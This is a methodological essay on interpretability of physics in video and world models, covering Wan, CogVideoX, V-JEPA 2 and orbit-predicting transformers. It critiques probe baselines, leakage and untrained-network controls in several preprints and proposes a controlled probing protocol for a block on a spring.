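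The preprint's strongest baseline is a linear regression on an average of the window. It reports no nonlinear baseline, no baseline that keeps the latent frames separate, and no untrained network. A physicist would compute the ball's position in each latent frame and the first and second differences of those positions. On clean latents, a regression on these features would probably close most of the gap for gravity.

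Averaging also helps explain the result at −40 dB. In Wan's latent, the disk covers roughly 1,300 to 2,600 positions over the whole clip. Averaging 2,000 noisy values shrinks the noise by a factor of about 45, but the remaining noise is still about twice as large as the signal. A method that took the disk's appearance from the clean first frame and searched the latent for the best-fitting path would use the faint signal more efficiently, but nobody has tested this method yet.

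### Evidence that the model combines frames

The activations are averaged over frames too, but gravity can still be read from them. The network must have combined information from different frames before the average, unless the measurement itself supplied the answer. Kneifl and colleagues tested this more directly by probing one latent frame at a time. For gravity, probes scored 0.07 to 0.12 on the clean latent and 0.41 to 0.81 on the activations. A single latent frame covers four frames of video, or eight for CogVideoX, where the transformer takes latent frames in pairs. This is too short for gravity to change the ball's speed much, so the low latent score is expected, and the high activation score is good evidence that attention moved information between frames. A few lines of code could also combine the frames, but this result supports the claim that the models do some of the calculation.

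The collision offers similar evidence. Each ball has one speed before contact and another after it. Activations from before the collision predicted the later speed 51% to 80% as well as activations from after it did, although the two speeds were almost uncorrelated. But the noised latent contains the whole clip, so the model could get the later speed from later frames without predicting the collision's outcome.

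### The disk follows the true ball

A second difficulty makes the activations look better rather than the baseline worse. Kneifl and colleagues placed the disk in each frame using the ball's true position from the simulator. A regression on those positions alone would recover speed, direction and gravity without any network, so it matters whether they can leak into the average.

Averaging activations over the moving disk can leak the ball's path to the probe if activations differ with a token's place in the frame. Suppose one component equals the token's horizontal coordinate. Its average over the disk is the ball's average horizontal position. With the sampling ranges for the rolling ball, this number alone would predict the horizontal part of the direction with an R² of 0.65, or 0.89 if the probe were also given the ball's starting position. The latent contains no such coordinates, except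 for what the floor's pattern reveals, so the path may leak into the activation probe but not the latent probe, even though both read the same disk.

As a control, Kneifl and colleagues moved a second disk of the same size along a mirror image of the ball's path, where there was no ball. If the scores depended only on coordinates, this decoy would do about as well as the real disk. The decoy retained some information about direction, which they acknowledge as a possible leak, but the disk on the ball was substantially more informative. At 0 dB, leakage therefore explains only part of the scores. For gravity in a single frame, the ball's height could account for an R² of at most 0.53, while the best score was 0.81.

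However, they ran the decoys at 0 dB, not at −40 dB. The disk follows the true path at every noise level, so the leak does not depend on how noisy the video is. The leak is therefore most likely to affect the finding that speed and direction are readable when the input is almost pure noise. Using the same disk on a network with random weights, or running a decoy at −40 dB, would show how much of that finding remains once the leak is accounted for.

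### Transfer and steering

To check that the probes do not depend on one scene, Kneifl and colleagues tested them on altered scenes. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the rolling ball with a can, the overhead camera with a side view, and two colliding balls with five. Without adjustment, the probes had a median R² of only 0.16, but their predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. Kneifl and colleagues therefore used ten videos from the new scene to correct the scale and offset, and kept the rest of the probe fixed.

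| Model | Median R², original scene | Median R², changed scene | Steered videos that reversed | Reversed by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.981 | 0.876 | 45% | 30% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.977 | 0.905 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.842 | 0.295 | 31% | 4% |

In Wan and CogVideoX, the probes evidently do not rely on the floor or the shape of the object. This result is of little help in comparing them with the input baseline, which was not tested for transfer. The ball's path determines its speed on a checkerboard as well as on wood, so a regression on the path would transfer too, as would any leak from the disk.

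The last two columns of the table come from a steering experiment, which tests whether the models use the information that the probes detect. Kneifl and colleagues took 52 random seeds from which each model generates a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations in the direction of the weights of a probe for rightward motion. The ball then rolled right in 31% to 45% of the videos, more often than when they requested rightward motion in the text prompt. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction never made a ball roll right.

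That control also shows how much damage the intervention does. When the intervention pushed towards leftward motion, which the videos already had, the tracking software still classified the ball as rolling left in 77% of Wan's videos but only 33% of Open-Sora's.

The steering also used a different probe from the averaged ones that produced the R² scores. It had a separate weight vector for each of the clip's tokens, so it can encode where a ball rolling right appears in each frame. The intervention may therefore work by supplying a series of positions rather than by changing a representation of direction. The averaged probes did not steer the videos, and there is no steering result for speed, momentum or gravity.

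### A video model with random weights

The preprint *RigidBench* probes another model, the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, and includes the untrained control missing from that study. Its 5,000 simulated training videos show everyday objects falling, bouncing and colliding in eight furnished scenes. For each object in each latent frame, the preprint averages the activations over the tokens the object covers, which the simulator again locates. It then probes that average for the object's position and whether the object is touching anything.

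It applies a linear probe and a neural network with 64 hidden units to three versions of the model: one with random weights, the published one, and one fine-tuned on the same 5,000 videos. The position scores are R². The contact scores are the chance that the probe rates a random case with contact above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. All scores are averages over 30 layers and five noise levels.

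| Weights | Position, linear | Position, nonlinear | Contact, linear | Contact, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Trained | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.864 |

For position, the trained model leads the random one by 0.32 with a linear probe but by only 0.11 with the nonlinear probe. *RigidBench* explains that the latent and the layout of the tokens already contain spatial information, which random layers pass on in mixed form. A linear probe can use only the part that is linear, as with the random features discussed earlier, while the nonlinear probe can recover much of the rest. The result supports the claim that training makes position easier for a linear probe to read, but most of what the nonlinear probe finds is available without training. The shuffled-label control did not reveal this, because its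 scores were close to chance for all three versions.

Some of the position score may come from recognising the room rather than locating the object. The target is the object's position in the coordinates of the whole scene, and each room has its own fixed tables and floors on which objects land. If these surfaces lie at different coordinates in different rooms, a probe can predict much of an object's position by recognising the room, perhaps from its colours. The probes were tested on new videos, but in the same eight rooms. The preprint doesn't include a baseline that predicts the average position for each room and surface, which would measure this effect.

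The same concern applies to its test of whether the model uses position. Removing about 34 of the 3,072 directions in the activations, chosen because they predict position, raised the denoising error by 0.602, compared with 0.012 for equally many random directions and 0.023 for a control that removed the same amount of variance. The model clearly depends on those directions. But if they also identify the room, removing them from every token would damage the background as well as the object.

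*RigidBench* seems to contradict Kneifl and colleagues on velocity. Their probes recovered a projectile's changing speed from Wan 2.1 with an R² of 0.97, while the linear velocity probe in *RigidBench* averaged −15 and the nonlinear one about 0. The scenes and models differ, but a score of −15 also suggests that the fit failed. A ridge regression with a large enough penalty would predict roughly the mean and score about 0. *RigidBench* trained its linear probes for a fixed 20 passes through the data and mentions no such penalty, so its low velocity scores are weak evidence that the model doesn't encode velocity.

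### Raw pixels as a baseline

In an older preprint, *The Power of Next-Frame Prediction for Learning Physical Laws*, Winterbottom, Kluvanec and colleagues (2024) gave their baseline the whole input without averaging. They trained a convolutional network and a small transformer to predict the next frame of simple simulated videos, such as bouncing balls, a pendulum and an asteroid orbiting a moon. They then froze each network and fitted one linear layer on the outputs of all its main layers to predict a constant of the simulation, such as the strength of gravity or the mass of the moon.

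They compared the error with two baselines, one that always predicts the best single value and one that applies a linear layer to the pixels of the same input frames. The frozen networks beat both on every task. The abstract states that pretraining improved the error by a factor of 1.28 to 6.24 over "a random model", but the results section gives scores only for the two baselines, which the preprint elsewhere describes as its notion of random performance. These scores don't show how well a network with random weights would do.

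The pixel baseline avoids the loss from averaging. Each pixel has its own weight in every frame, so for a single ball of fixed size and brightness, the regression can compute the ball's position and take second differences. But in most of the tasks, a linear regression on pixels cannot calculate the target quantity exactly, however much data it receives. A pendulum's gravity depends on its length and on its acceleration divided by the sine of its angle. The masses of colliding blocks depend on a ratio of velocity changes. In the bouncing videos, the number, size and brightness of the balls vary.

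The pixel baseline also has far fewer features than the network. Five frames of 64 by 64 pixels contain about 20,000 numbers, while the convolutional network's first unit alone outputs about 262,000. An untrained network with random convolutions would output just as many nonlinear features. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the improvement over the pixels comes from those features or from learning to predict the next frame.

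### Speed, acceleration and direction by layer

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues ask at which layer physical quantities become readable. They probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of real videos. Their test clips show one ball moving in a straight line for 16 frames, in one of eight directions. In 392 clips the ball moves at one of seven constant speeds, and in another 280 it starts at rest and accelerates at one of five constant rates. The probes were mostly linear and read activations averaged over all positions and times.

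Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, roughly the depth where they could also distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone.

They checked whether any task would show the same pattern. Counting objects and classifying images did not, but detecting shuffled frames did. They also compared the probes' directions with random ones. These controls help show that the transition concerns motion over time, but they don't include a regression on the pixels or an untrained network.

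A very simple pixel baseline should predict speed well. The ball is 0.6 metres wide and moves at most 0.29 metres between frames, so the area of the picture that changes from one frame to the next is almost proportional to the ball's speed, whatever its direction and starting point. A regression on this area should have an R² close to 1 as long as the ball stays in view. V-JEPA 2 takes in frames two at a time, so even a first layer with random weights could provide a similar measure.

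Joseph and colleagues find that probes can read acceleration as early in the network as velocity, and argue that the networks don't need to compute velocity first. But in the acceleration clips every ball starts from rest, so its average speed is exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe that reads only average speed would therefore recover acceleration perfectly. The balls would have to start at different speeds for a test to separate the two.

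The size of the changed area doesn't indicate direction, but direction can still be calculated from the pixels by finding the ball in the first and last frames. A linear regression on the ball's displacement would reach an R² of 0.80 for these speeds, and dividing the displacement by its length would raise this to 1. The late appearance of direction therefore doesn't show that it is hard to obtain from the video. Joseph and colleagues found that the early layers of V-JEPA 2 already carry signals about direction, but in a form tied to particular places in the frame. After the transition, a probe can read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame works on the other. Averaging over the frame can then preserve direction.

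One of their interventions gives better evidence than the probe scores of what the network itself computes. In the transition layers, they blocked attention between patches close together in space and time. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. The form of direction that the probe can read therefore depends on comparisons the trained network makes between neighbouring patches in those layers.

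## How can an experiment keep the input from giving the answer away?

Input baselines measure how much a window reveals about a quantity. Researchers who simulate their data can also choose the trajectories and the target so that the window's simplest statistics reveal little about the target. There are several ways to do this, but none of them removes every shortcut.

### Matching windows on simple statistics

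Suppose two blocks of unit mass oscillate with an amplitude of 0.5, one at ω = 2 and the other at ω = 4. A window of 3.14 seconds covers one period of the slower block and two of the faster one. The positions in both windows have the same mean and the same variance, 0.125, but the energies are 0.5 and 2.0 joules. A probe that has learned to multiply the variance by 4, which gives the correct energy for every block with ω = 2, would predict 0.5 joules for both.

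One can build a whole dataset like this by drawing each trajectory's amplitude A and energy E independently and setting ω = √(2E)/A. The variance over whole periods then carries no information about the energy. Windows that cut off part of a period can bring back some of the relation, so a regression of energy on variance is a useful check. It also helps to include windows that differ in variance but not in energy. A block with an amplitude of 0.25 and ω = 4 has an energy of 0.5 joules, like the slower block above, so a probe for energy should give the same value for both.

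Fitting and testing a probe on matched windows shows whether the activations contain information about energy beyond the matched statistics. Fitting it on ordinary windows and then testing it on matched ones shows whether it was relying on those statistics.

However, matching can exclude a list of shortcuts but not all of them, because some statistic of the input always determines an input-computable quantity. In the two windows above, the average squared change between readings 0.1 seconds apart is 0.0050 for the slower block and 0.0197 for the faster one. Dividing by the squared time step gives 0.50 and 1.97, which are almost exactly the energies. If a researcher matched the windows on this statistic too, the energies would be nearly equal and there would be nothing left to probe.

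### Hiding a parameter

A researcher can also vary a parameter between trajectories without giving it to the network, so the network has to infer it from context. Garg did this with the between-study variance τ² in simulated studies. Garg drew τ² independently of the sampling variances, so its floor was zero. Probes recovered it with an R² of 0.64, against a ceiling of 0.76.

A hidden parameter may still be easy to calculate from the input. As Garg points out, statisticians have a standard formula for τ², the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, which measures how far the studies' scatter exceeds what their sampling variances would produce. A probe that finds τ² may only be reproducing this estimate. Similarly, three readings determine a spring's hidden frequency. A baseline that receives the whole window should therefore include the standard estimator among its features.

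A sudden change in the motion makes the energy harder to calculate from simple statistics. Suppose the network receives positions and velocities, and the block oscillates for 60 time steps before someone moves it to x = 0.3 and gives it a velocity of 0.8. Its new energy is 0.50 joules if ω = 2 and 1.04 joules if ω = 4. The last state isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and the variance of the window mostly reflects the motion before the change. Finding the new energy requires combining the frequency from before the change with the state after it, which a short program can do but which can't be done with the mean, variance and maximum alone. The network's training data also needs to include such changes, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the input was unfamiliar.

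### Removing the predictable part of the target

Another approach is to regress the energy on features of the input, subtract the prediction, and probe for the remainder. This can fail badly if the regression is linear.

Suppose amplitude A and frequency ω vary uniformly, A between 0.5 and 1.5 and ω between 1 and 4. A linear regression of energy on A² and ω² explains 86% of its variance. Since E = ½A²ω², the remainder is half the product of A²'s deviation from its mean and ω²'s deviation from its mean. Any layer that multiplied A² by ω² would let a linear probe predict this remainder with an R² of 1. A researcher might then conclude that the network had found something beyond amplitude and frequency, although these completely determine the energy. Subtracting a linear regression on raw positions instead would remove nothing, by the sign-reversal argument.

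A nonlinear regression avoids this mistake, but on clean data its residual may contain only its own approximation errors. A probe's R² on that residual would then measure how well the activations predict the regression's errors. Researchers should therefore report how much of the original variance remains in the residual. They should also fit the regression without the test trajectories.

When the features are correlated with the activations, subtracting the features' prediction from the target but not from the activations underestimates what the activations add. Conditional probing avoids this by fitting the features and the activations together.

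### Testing on another system

A shortcut that works for one set of trajectories may fail for another. For example, a regression fitted to predict energy from the variance for blocks with ω = 2 predicts only a quarter of the true energy for blocks with ω = 4. Researchers can therefore fit a probe on one range of frequencies and test it on another, or fit it on springs and test it on pendulums.

How much a transfer test rules out depends on the baseline, which must be tested on the same transfer. In one of Garg's language-model cases, truth probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classified negated translations with 0.96–0.99 accuracy, while a classifier using only the wording was at chance. In another, which concerned users' personal attributes, training the text classifier on conversations from a different language model lowered its accuracy from 0.92–0.98 to 0.76–0.90.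 The classifier lost some of its shortcuts but remained well above chance.

For springs, a regression that uses the correct formula for energy works at every frequency, so a probe's success at new frequencies can't show that it has found more than this formula. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may encode energy on a different scale for motions unlike those in its training data.

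### Quantities the network had no reason to compute

If a probe recovers a useless quantity as well as it recovers energy, its score for energy is poor evidence that energy has a special role in the network. The useless quantity should be about as hard to calculate as energy. For the block on the spring, a good choice is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½v² − ½ω²x², which has the same two terms as the energy but is uncorrelated with it if every phase is equally likely. A linear probe would have an R² of 1 for energy and 0 for the difference on a layer that carried only the total energy, but 1 for both on a layer that carried the two terms separately.

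This control assumes that the network had no use for the quantity, which researchers can rarely be sure of. Also, the total energy stays constant along a trajectory while the difference between the two energies changes, and a network may encode constant features for reasons unrelated to physics.

In the preprint *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) trained networks on videos of a pendulum and of a moving dot. They gave each video its own noise pattern, which stayed the same in every frame. The networks had to match a prediction of a later frame with the right frame among alternatives from other videos. With strong noise, the networks mostly encoded the pattern, because it identified the video, and probes for the pendulum's angle did little better than guessing. When the alternatives came from the same video, the pattern no longer helped, and the probes did about as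 well as a network trained directly to predict the angle.

The energy of a frictionless pendulum is constant, so it can identify a video in the same way, and a network trained to tell trajectories apart might encode energy for that reason alone. A better control target for such a network would be another quantity that stays constant within each trajectory, such as a background brightness chosen at random for each one.

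### A protocol for the block on the spring

The plan below combines these devices with the earlier baselines and controls. Its baseline R² values follow from the formulas for the block.

1. State the claim before fitting any probe. Here the claim is that training a transformer to forecast positions makes energy linearly decodable at the last position, beyond what a linear regression obtains from A² and ω². Decide in advance that only a gain of at least 0.05 in R² counts.
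2. Simulate 2,000 new trajectories with the amplitudes and frequencies from the subtraction example and random phases. Cut four windows of 63 positions, 0.1 seconds apart, from each. Assign whole trajectories to the three sets: 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing.
3. Fit a series of increasingly strong input baselines. A linear regression on the positions should score 0. Fitting a cosine to each window gives A and ω. A regression on A² should then score 0.36, one on A² and ω² should score 0.86, and adding their product should raise this to 1.
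4. Train five transformers from different random starting weights, and keep a copy of each set of starting weights as an untrained network. For each of the ten, choose the layer and the ridge penalty on the validation trajectories.
5. Give each trajectory's energy to another trajectory, keeping its four windows together, and repeat the whole fit, including the choice of layer. Do this 200 times.
6. Add the activations to the regression on A² and ω², and record the gain for trained and untrained networks. Use separate ridge penalties for the two features and the activations, since a penalty strong enough for thousands of activations could shrink the features' weights too.
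7. Draw 500 test trajectories at random with replacement, taking all four windows of each, and recalculate the gain. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form a confidence interval.
8. Repeat the probes for kinetic minus potential energy at the last reading. Then fit the energy probes and baselines on frequencies below 3 and test them on frequencies above 3.

The regression in step 6 leaves out the product of A² and ω² because a baseline that includes it already scores 1, so no gain would be possible. The claim is modest because the gain can be at most 0.14, and because a network that reached it would have made available a product that can be calculated directly from A and ω.

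If step 7 resampled the 2,000 test windows individually and the errors within a trajectory were nearly identical, the interval would be half as wide as it should be. Each interval also applies to one network, so each of the five trained networks needs its own.

The table shows which conclusions different results would support. A tie means the whole confidence interval for a difference lies within 0.05 of zero. An interval from −0.10 to 0.12 is inconclusive.

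| Result | What one can say |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than with shuffled energies | There is no evidence that energy is linearly decodable, but the network may encode it nonlinearly |
| The probe beats the shuffles but ties with the untrained networks | Energy is linearly decodable, but there is no sign that training helped |
| The trained networks beat the untrained ones but tie with squared and multiplied inputs | Training made energy easier to read than random layers do, but a short formula does equally well |
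| Only the trained networks add to the regression on A² and ω² | Training made something like their product linearly available, although the window already determined it |
| The probe recovers energy and the control quantity equally well | The activations contain the terms that make up energy, but there is no sign that the network adds them together |
| The probe fails at new frequencies, where the input formula still works | The probe found a relation that holds only in the range it was fitted to |
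| With noise or a hidden mass, the probe scores above the ceiling | There is probably a leak, a faulty label or an underestimated ceiling |

### Testing how a network adapts

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a test that doesn't rely on decoding. They argue that if several quantities are decodable from a network, a probe can't show which one the network uses. They look instead at how the network learns something new from a few examples. Many functions fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these functions rather than others.

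They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. The test then had five steps:

1. Name the state that should govern the motion, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of the state as its target.
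3. Fine-tune the network on each dataset, meaning that training continues on the new task.
4. For pairs of new inputs, measure how similar the network's predictions are across the datasets.
5. Compare the result with an oracle, a model that receives the true state.

A network that relies on the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This network often made different predictions for similar states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

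Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force and searched for a formula that reproduced its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance between the planet and its star. With the oracle, the same search found Newton's law every time. The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions, since such a search will return a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law.

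The oracle may also have an unfair advantage because its state includes the planets' masses, which are hard to infer from the transformer's input. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. It does affect the star's motion, but even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units, and the transformer receives positions in bins 0.014 astronomical units wide. An oracle that had to estimate the state from the same binned positions would be a fairer standard.

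For Othello, the comparison includes networks fine-tuned from random weights. The table gives the transformer's scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

| | Random starting weights | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different predictions for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |

Training on moves didn't make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart. Four other architectures became more consistent on identical boards after training, but also worse at telling different ones apart. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves.

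Passing this test would show that a network tends to use the state when it learns a new task, which neither a probe nor an input baseline can establish. It wouldn't show that the network had found anything that isn't already in its input, because a simple program can also pass by calculating the state from the trajectory and fitting a linear regression to it.

### A reply with shorter windows

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the orbit transformer's failure to the way it receives positions. Each coordinate falls into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially unrelated. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that the network can't compute distances or forces without accurate positions.

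They therefore gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, which made long forecasts more stable. Each system in their data had one planet, and the gravitational strength was always the same. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, probed every layer, and reported the best one.

| Positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the orbit |
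|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that networks with short windows learn a Newtonian model, which calculates forces, and networks with long windows learn a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and extends it. The networks with long windows made better forecasts.

These are decoding results, so they don't show how the networks would do on the test by Vafa and colleagues. The force can also be computed from the input, because with a fixed gravitational strength it depends only on the planet's current position, which is in the input. For circular orbits of the sizes in the data, a linear regression on the position would have an R² of 0.28 for the force's horizontal and vertical components and 0 for its magnitude. Adding each coordinate divided by the cube of the distance would raise the R² for the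 components to 1, and the inverse square of the distance gives the magnitude. The main text reports no baseline computed from the input.

For the network with two positions, there is a further reason to expect a high score. When the time step Δt is short, each component of the force per unit mass is approximately

[x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)] / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of the forecast and the two inputs. If a late layer holds all three, a linear probe can calculate the force components, whatever method the network used for its forecast. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the star, so it may not account for the whole score of 0.999.

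Comparing the two window lengths is more informative than looking at either score alone. Both networks receive the current position, and on clean data two successive positions determine the whole orbit, so the differences in the table reflect how the networks process their input. These differences may not come from training, because even with random weights, a network that averages over 100 positions may make the current force harder to read than one that averages over two. Testing untrained networks with both window lengths would show how much of the difference training produced.

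### When adaptation changes the network

In a preprint, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the adaptation test may destroy the structure it is meant to detect, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting force on 50 test sets unlike the training data, scoring each by the correlation between its predictions and the true force.

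| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Linear regression on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, individual components' correlations with the planet's speed and distance weakened by about 0.15 in the most altered parts of the network, while correlations with mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They list only one learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.001, so it is unclear how much of the weakening a lower rate would have avoided.

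The frozen probe shows that the force was linearly decodable before fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network builds on such information when it learns a new task. A network that discards the information during fine-tuning fails their test even if the information was there at the start, so the probe result doesn't refute theirs.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues probed networks that forecast a simulated supernova poorly. The best linear probe's predictions of the gas's energy had a correlation of 0.21 with the true values. Fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 0.71 and cut the typical error from 140% to 18%. They conclude that the network learned the task during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an untrained copy, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, would test this directly.

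The preprint's claim to have recovered physical laws has a weak input baseline. In a two-dimensional simulation of turbulent gas, a probe on the frozen network predicted total internal energy with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 for a linear regression on the raw input. In this simulation, the energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over all grid points, and pressure is one of the four inputs at each point, so adding up the pressures would give a correlation close to 1.

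The regression did so badly because it had a separate weight for each of about 65,000 inputs and only a few simulations to learn from. The probe on the activations used the same weights at every grid point and then summed the results. A baseline with that structure would have needed only four weights and an offset, and would probably have beaten the network. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that described their probe's predictions and found 1.48 times the pressure. They take this as a sign that the network encodes the energy law, but the probe could have got the same result from the pressure field in the network's input.
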